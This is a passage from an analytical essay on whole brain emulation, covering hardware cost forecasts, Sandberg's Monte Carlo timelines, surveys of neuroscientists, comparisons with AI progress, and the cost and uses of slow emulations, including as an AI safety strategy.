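| Spiking neurons | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolism | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| Single molecules | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

All these dates are supposed to be for a $1 million computer, but the printed dates on the faster trend fit a $100 million one, probably because the trend starts from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that cost about that much. The last column gives the corrected dates.

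The faster trend was too optimistic even after the correction. The fastest supercomputer in 2019, Summit, cost around $200 million and reached 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would have cost about $1.3 billion. El Capitan cost around $600 million, or about $330 million for each 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with H100s would take about 15,000 of them, which would cost $370 million at $25,000 each, before counting the network and the building. So in 2026 the hardware still costs more than 300 times the roadmap's 2019 figure of $1 million.

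The slower trend has been much more accurate. It implies a price of about $440 million in 2026, slightly above the actual price. For a $1 billion budget, Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 19 years from the trend's dates, which gives 2023 for spiking neurons. In 2022, Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimates that computing per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article on his work. That is tenfold every 5.7 years. If it continues, a $1 million machine will reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s around 2040.

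The hardware for a slow copy would arrive sooner, by 5.7 years for each tenfold slowdown, or about 12 years for a 120-fold slowdown. But a slow copy needs as much memory as a fast one, and the memory forecast was also too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8 petabytes by 2019, or 12.5 cents a gigabyte. Ordinary computer memory cost several dollars a gigabyte that year.

### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

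Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single date with a spread of dates. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times. In each of 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg's program drew:

- the level of detail the copy needs, usually within a level or so of electrophysiology;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
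- a future for computer prices, fitted to a random resampling of past data, on a curve that eventually levels off;
- a starting date for serious work on scanning, at any time in the next 30 years;
- the time needed to make scanning work, typically about ten years;
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a running model, with a much wider spread.

Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. In the scenarios where it arrives, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% come before 2040. In another 20% of scenarios, computers never become good enough. If those count as failures, the date by which emulation has a 50% chance of arriving moves to somewhere between 2064 and 2080.

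Hardware was the last thing to arrive in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares depend heavily on the price data and on the curve fitted to it, as Sandberg found by trying alternatives:

| Computer price trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Scenarios that never succeed | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware |
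| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Hardware |

The assumption of endless growth gives the latest dates because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing, including its slow decades, misses the faster progress after 2000.

Sandberg wrote that readers should take the dates "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. His guess about how much detail an emulation needs now looks too demanding, or at least more demanding than the 2025 estimates. The richer 2025 scenario needs about 700 times less computing than the roadmap's electrophysiology level, a difference equal to 16 to 18 years of falling prices. If that scenario is detailed enough, neuroscience replaces hardware as the usual cause of delay.

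Whether hardware or neuroscience is ready last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware is last, a mouse emulation should come 11 to 19 years before a human one on the roadmap's trends, because a mouse needs a thousandth of the computing power. If neuroscience is last, powerful enough computers will already exist. A field that had seemed stuck for decades could then suddenly produce a human emulation, and it might be cheap enough to run many copies at once.

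### Kurzweil, Markram and the billion-euro brain

Kurzweil used the same method for his forecasts, but with a lower estimate of the computing power needed. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. This is a fiftieth of the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, and on the slower price trend it brings the date forward by about 11 years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave the end of the 2030s as a conservative date for uploading a person.

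Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, made a bolder prediction in 2009, when he told a TED conference in Oxford that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union backed a much larger successor, the Human Brain Project. Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience* described it at the time as an attempt to simulate the brain at every scale, with a billion euros over ten years.

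Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, or one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. By then hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter attacking the Human Brain Project's aims and management. Markram lost control of the project, which turned towards shared software, data and computing services for other researchers. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024. Neither had emulated a brain. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

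This is good evidence against ten-year promises, but weaker evidence about what a billion euros could do now. Markram's teams had no connectome of any mammal, so they had to use rules to fill in most of the wiring, a problem that faster computers wouldn't have solved.

### What researchers expect now

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, wrote in a January 2026 essay for Asimov Press that he expected an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so a human emulation might not arrive until almost the end of the century.

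Wellcome's goal implies a mouse connectome between 2033 and 2038, so meeting the mouse date would require an emulation within a few years of that. The human budget also depends on prices continuing to fall, since the same essay puts a first human connectome at about $100 billion at current costs. Schons is forecasting a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or personality.

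In May 2026, the Allen Institute described the report that Schons led, writing that human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and giving the same three to eight years for the fly and the fish. The institute's estimates aren't independent of the report, which one of its researchers co-wrote.

Neuroscientists outside the field expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had abstracts at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. Participants then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone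 would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 2125 date for human emulation is approximate because participants chose the nearest year from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so 2125 could stand for anything from 2110 to 2137. Response rates were also low, at 12% for the memory researchers and 7% for the conference group. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for uploading probably didn't determine who replied.

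The two forecasts differ most over small animals. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or fish between 2029 and 2034, while the median neuroscientist surveyed doesn't expect one of a worm with 302 neurons until 2045. This is partly because a crawling worm is hard to record, as its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The survey also set a stricter standard, and Schons's date depends on about $100 million of funding. Even so, the forecasts are more than a decade apart on the easiest part of the problem, and the next few years should show which is closer. If there is still no convincing fly emulation by 2034, the late 2040s will look far too early for a human one.

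### Forecasts for AI that doesn't copy a brain

Forecast timelines for other kinds of AI are now much shorter. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon'*). By this he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, which is close to human-level AI as defined here. Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. Legg was referring to what he calls minimal AGI, a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a lower standard than Hassabis's.

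Both men work for a company that sells AI, but AI systems already do a great deal. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

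METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined this as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them much sooner. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, and a model from February 2026 had one of about 12 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a year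 of one person's work, in the autumn of 2028.

There are good reasons not to treat that date as a forecast of human-level AI. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside AI companies is much messier and that models' time horizons there are far shorter. OpenAI's own figures support this. Its agents succeeded 46% of the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's number. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

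AI is also starting to speed up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the figure.

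The comparison with emulation doesn't require any of these numbers to be very accurate. Hassabis's forecast points to AGI in 2028 or 2029. If it took five times as long as he expects, it would arrive between 2036 and 2041, still well before Schons's central date for a human emulation. An emulation also does no useful intellectual work until most of its parts are in place, whereas current AI systems are already useful despite large gaps in their abilities.

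### Was emulation the more predictable route?

In 2008 there was a respectable argument for expecting emulation to arrive before other forms of human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed reachable by extending existing technology, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". They had good reason to think so, since AI forecasts had a poor record and nobody knew which discovery would produce a thinking machine.

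Some of these forecasts have held up well. The slower price trend came within about a third of the actual cost of computing 18 years later, and few long-range technology forecasts are as accurate. Scanning is similarly predictable, because a planner can estimate capacity from the number of microscopes.

The step between the scan and the running model is hard to predict. Sandberg himself accepts in his 2014 paper that nobody can estimate progress on an open-ended problem like this, because researchers find out what kind of problem it is only after making a lot of progress. Having a well-defined goal doesn't make this much easier. Researchers have known since 1986 what a worm emulation would have to do, and it still doesn't exist. The goal is also vaguer than it sounded, because researchers can't agree how good a copy has to be.

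AI developers, meanwhile, found rough measures of progress without settling what intelligence is. They could train a larger model, test it, sell it, and learn from each version what to try next. Time horizons are a flawed measure, but they track something that matters to users. Emulation has no equivalent measure, and simulations reached the human brain's neuron count in 2024 without producing a mind.

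So the argument was right about the engineering but wrong about the science. Even if it had been right about both, emulation could be a predictable route to human-level AI and still take longer than other approaches.

### What could put emulation first

A long halt to other AI is the most obvious way emulation could arrive first. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects very rapid progress in 2027 but notes that a pause, or an agreement among the companies to go slower, would lengthen the timelines. But for emulation to arrive first, a halt would have to last around 20 years by Schons's central estimate, and perhaps a century by the neuroscientists' estimate.

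The design of the halt would matter too. Governments would probably enforce it by restricting large clusters of AI chips, but a human emulation needs tens of thousands of those chips, as well as AI software to trace neurons. The halt would therefore have to exempt both, and inspectors would have to tell a brain simulation from a training run.

The other possibility is much larger funding. Worldwide spending on basic neuroscience has averaged about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), and only a small part of it goes to emulation. A $50 billion project to emulate a human brain would take that entire budget for a century. Spending on that scale is possible, since AI companies spend several times $50 billion every year.

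Money would help more with equipment and staffing than with the open scientific questions. The first $100 million would probably do the most to settle when human emulation could arrive, because a serious attempt to emulate a fly or a fish would show how much data an accurate model needs and which details it can leave out. Funders could then tell whether a human project needed only greater scale or still lacked some basic discovery. But that attempt would take years, and if Hassabis is even roughly right, it might finish after human-level AI had arrived.

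### How AI could bring emulation forward

Very capable AI would make the later emulation dates obsolete. It could trace neurons, write faster simulators, design experiments and look for the rules that govern synapses. A neuroscientist who answered 2125 while expecting research to continue at its usual pace could be most of a century too late.

Schons doubts that the gains would multiply through the whole project, because its dozens of steps depend on one another and laboratory work would still limit its speed.

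If AI could do all the software and analysis instantly from the start of 2030, three trial runs on mice at two months each would still take until July. Preparing a human brain would take several more weeks and scanning it would take a year, so the first copy might run in the second half of 2031. This schedule is optimistic because it requires 16,000 microscopes to be ready and the mouse trials to be enough to get the rules for learning right, so a few years seems more likely.

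On that timetable, emulation would arrive decades earlier than most neuroscientists expect, but only because human-level AI had come first and sped up the work. People would then need a reason to build an emulation other than getting a machine that can think.

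## What would a slow or costly emulation be good for?

For most intellectual work, a slow or expensive emulation would have to compete with living people and other kinds of AI. It would have no competition if a buyer wanted something that only the emulated person's brain contains, and the buyer might then accept a long delay.

### Hanson's economy of copies

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes a society in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Ems run at very different speeds, and between about a millionth of human speed and a million times human speed, the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. This is because the brain does so much in parallel. A computer that simulates someone at half speed needs only half as many processors for twice as long, so an hour of thought, as the em experiences it, costs the same at either speed.

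If this is right, slowness is a choice rather than a defect. A buyer in a hurry rents a fast copy at a high hourly price, and a patient buyer gets the same thinking later from a cheap, slow one. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that managers, negotiators and anyone racing a competitor would pay for speed. A very fast programmer might write a large program alone to avoid coordinating a team. Emulations that operate machinery would match its pace, and those that talk to people would run at about human speed.

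Copying spreads the cost of training. An employer can train one emulation for a job and then make a million copies. If the training took 2,000 hours of thought at $8,000 an hour, it would cost $16 million, or $16 per copy. Hanson expects most of the work to be done by "spurs", copies that start fresh in the morning and end or retire after the day's work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to simulate their evenings and sleep. They also learn nothing that lasts, which would suit an emulation whose learning rules were unreliable.

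Slowing an em down eventually stops saving money, because a slow copy needs as much memory as a fast one. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest speed worth using is between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An em running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

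All of this assumes that emulations arrive before other human-level AI. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) states this assumption explicitly, and *The Age of Em* supposes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems appear. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that brains are far better integrated than ordinary software, so matching them would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. Investment has now reached that scale. If other AI comes first, as current forecasts suggest, ems will have to compete with it on price.

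### The price of an hour of thought

Damon Binder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the most detailed costing. It estimates that an emulation would need 20,000 H100 GPUs at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

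The number of chips is the weakest input to the cost estimate. Binder says a copy's data would take up three to five petabytes and need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, but at 80 gigabytes a chip, that much data would fill 37,500 to 62,500. The lower counts depend on compressing the data and discarding weak synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after that. This is a particular concern for a customer who wants one person's memories, since some of them may depend on weak synapses. Running 62,500 chips would cost $125,000 an hour, or $25,000 per hour of thought at five times human speed.

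Even the central case doesn't quite fit, because its two petabytes would fill 25,000 chips. An appendix also counts the saving from less precise arithmetic twice, which gives about 5,000 chips for the arithmetic when its figures imply about 9,000. This error doesn't affect the price, because memory requires more chips than either figure. Binder says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, so the costing is best treated as a rough calculation that still needs checking.

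The errors are small compared with the difference in cost between the copy and the professional. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 5.7 years, that gap would take 9 to 13 years to close, or longer if memory prices fall more slowly.

Other AI is much cheaper than either. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which cost 3 to 9 cents at the prices Binder uses. An emulated person who took three hours to write it at $40,000 an hour would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This understates the AI's cost, since current models often do a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. Even with a hundred words of reasoning for every word of the memo, though, the model would still be more than ten thousand times cheaper.

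Binder also points out that the 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. He doesn't expect emulations to catch up, because a faithful copy has to simulate the brain's activity, much of which has nothing to do with abstract thought.

The supply of chips also limits the number of copies. Binder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. One percent of them could run 20. Hanson's million copies would need 20 billion chips. With only 20 copies, the $16 million training cost comes to $800,000 per copy, which would buy 100 hours of thought at Binder's lowest price. Copying still spreads the training cost fairly well, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running each copy.

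### Does a slower copy cost less?

Running the emulation ten times slower on Binder's cluster makes an hour of its thought cost ten times as much, because the chips are there mainly for their memory and the slower emulation still needs all of them.

A machine designed for slow copies could have fewer processors and cheaper storage. At real time, the arithmetic needs about 9,000 chips, which cost $18,000 an hour. A machine running S times slower needs only 1/S as many, but it runs S times as long, so the arithmetic for an hour of thought costs $18,000 at any speed. Storage is different. At the $20 per terabyte per month that Binder gives for cloud storage, two petabytes cost about $55 an hour for as long as the machine runs. An hour of thought therefore costs

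$18,000 + $55 × S.

| Slowdown factor | On the 20,000-GPU cluster | On an ideal slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400,000 | $19,000 |
| 100 | $4 million | $24,000 |
| 1,000 | $40 million | $73,000 |

The right-hand column is a lower limit, because ordinary cloud storage is probably much too slow to supply the synapse data, especially at a slowdown factor of 10. Even so, storage overtakes arithmetic at a factor of about 330, whereas Hanson estimated a million or more. The difference probably comes partly from newer simulation methods, which do very little arithmetic for each synapse they store.

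Hanson is right that a well-designed slow copy needn't cost much more per thought than a fast one, at least down to about a hundredth of human speed. But slowing down only reduces the cost per calendar day, and never brings the price anywhere near $200 per hour of experience. Hanson expects old ems to retire to very slow, cheap computers. At a thousandth of human speed, the ideal machine would cost about $640,000 a year, and the retiree would experience less than nine hours in that time.

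### Experiments on a simulated brain

Maximilian Schons writes in Asimov Press that he first became interested in emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer. He is now less sure of that motive because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on emulation's value to science. An emulation would combine the realism of a brain with the convenience of a computer model. Researchers could try some experiments, for example in mental health research, on an emulation before trying them on living subjects. They could also test ideas about how the firing of neurons gives rise to personality or consciousness.

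Speed matters little for brief events. The 2024 Fudan simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which at a slowdown factor of 120 means ten hours of computing. A researcher studying how a seizure spreads could easily wait that long. Unlike with a patient, they could then reset the model to the same starting point, silence one group of cells and run it again.

Slow illnesses are much harder to study with an emulation. An antidepressant typically takes several weeks to work, and the model would have to simulate all of those weeks, including changes in the synapses that nobody yet knows how to model. Many experiments also don't need a whole human brain. Simulating a mouse's brain, or a single region of a human one, would take far less computing power and would probably answer some of the same questions.

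A realistic model also creates an ethical problem. If an emulated person can suffer, giving them depression to test a drug is an experiment on a person. Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, so even leaving one running unattended might be cruel.

### A record of one person

A scan could also preserve a person's memories for their family or for historians. Storing two petabytes would cost $480,000 a year at Binder's price, and offline storage would presumably be cheaper. The emulation would run only when someone had a question. It wouldn't need to learn, since the operator could reset it after each conversation, and a model with fixed synapses might stay coherent long enough to answer. But without accurate synapse strengths, it might describe things that never happened, and nobody could check with the original person.

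Short answers would be affordable. Ten seconds of thought on the ideal slow machine would cost about $50 at a slowdown factor of 10 and about $200 at 1,000. On the GPU cluster, the same answer would cost about $1,100 and $110,000, respectively.

### A working example of human values

Some people hope to study human values in an emulation to help AI developers decide how their own systems should behave. Researchers could present the emulation with the same moral dilemma many times, changing one detail each time, and see which parts of the brain affected the answer. This needs less running time than office work.

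Binder doubts that a slow or costly emulation would add much. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview people instead of destructively scanning their brains. People's values also differ, so a fair sample would require many scans. Research on the brain's reward circuits might help AI developers, but most of its results would come long before anyone finished an emulation.

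These are good reasons not to wait for an emulation. But text and interviews show only what people say about their values, while an emulation would also show what produces their choices. The hardest thing to study would be how someone's values change after years of reflection, because a slow copy could take centuries to simulate those years, and nobody would know whether it had drifted from the original.

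### Would copies of trusted people make AI safer?

The more ambitious hope is that emulations could do the thinking themselves. A copy of a person would have human values from the start because it would use the same mechanisms as a human brain, whereas developers of other AI have to train values in and then find out whether the training worked. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests that emulations might help people build safe AI, although a world with them would not itself be stable. One plan is to copy researchers whom people already trust and run the copies quickly while AI is becoming dangerous. Another is to improve a copy gradually until it is far more intelligent than any human.

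The most damaging reply is that emulations would probably arrive after other AI, when many of the decisions they were meant to improve had already been made. Even *Digital people could make AI safer*, a forum post sympathetic to the idea, accepts that there is only a small chance of getting digital people first. The post suggests that some of the research could help sooner, for example by producing better connections between brains and computers.

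Cost makes the first plan look worse. A hundred copies, each doing 2,000 hours of work at human speed, would cost $8 billion and use two million chips. A hundred living experts would do the same work for $40 million. At five times human speed, the copies would cost $1.6 billion and finish much sooner. That might be worth paying in an emergency, but the project could hire thousands more people with the same money.

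An imperfect copy might also be hard to trust. Binder thinks that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Hanson worried similarly about models that are almost good enough but get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Even small differences can matter, since Binder notes that changing a single amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. A copy with slightly damaged judgement might pass every short test, and people might then trust it because of the original's reputation.

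Even a perfect copy would face a situation no human has faced, with duplicates of itself and perhaps a great deal of power. Binder adds that people will probably understand the inside of a language model better than that of an emulation, because they will have spent far more effort testing language models. It is hard to say how much this matters. Researchers could record every simulated neuron, and people have long experience judging human character, but nobody has practice inferring a person's intentions from recordings of 86 billion neurons.

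Under the second plan, each improvement would also put at risk the values that were the reason for starting with a person, because making someone much more intelligent would change their brain far more than a drug does. Other developers would have to stop improving their own AI in the meantime, even though it would be easier to improve than an emulation.

Binder therefore thinks emulations could matter for safety mainly if governments had halted other AI and the halt might not last. Suppose it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and the copies take T months to build. Funding that brings them forward by Δ months helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those months, which has a probability of about

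h × Δ × e^(−hT).

This probability is highest when h = 1/T. Binder estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring emulation forward by 0.3 months. With T at 12 months, the probability is at most 0.9%, and he uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. He also assumes a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and that having them in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of three in a million. The 1% is a guess, but even at 10% the reduction would be only three in 100,000.

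Research towards emulation could also make matters worse by giving AI companies useful discoveries about the brain, as the forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues. One commenter mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which he thought could do more good than harm. This exception seems sensible, since AI companies have little use for a wiring map.

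### Slowdowns of 10, 100 and 1,000

| Task | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second answer about a memory | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| One-minute seizure | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| Ten minutes on a moral dilemma | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7 days |
| Eight-hour working day | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| Six weeks on an antidepressant | 60 weeks | 11.5 years | 115 years |

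An emulation running ten times slower than a living brain could still serve nearly all the scientific and personal uses, including a drug trial if the model can learn properly. It would also be fast enough for some ordinary work. Hanson suggested in 1994 that early uploads might write novels or do mathematics, which need little contact with the outside world. But a novel that took 2,000 hours of thought would cost at least $38 million, so a publisher would need a strong reason to want that particular author. Copies of trusted researchers would be little help in an emergency, because living colleagues would think ten times faster.

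When the copy runs 100 times slower than a human brain, talking to it becomes more like exchanging letters. It is still practical to ask the copy about its memories, to ask it for a single moral judgement, or to run experiments on brief events. Most paid work is impractical, as is research on anything that takes weeks to develop.

If the emulation ran 1,000 times slower than real time, researchers could still study a seizure overnight, and a historian could ask the copy a few questions each day. The copy would take a week to respond to a moral dilemma, which is tolerable for a single case but not for a long series on one machine. The stored record would remain useful at any speed, since researchers could run it later on a faster computer.
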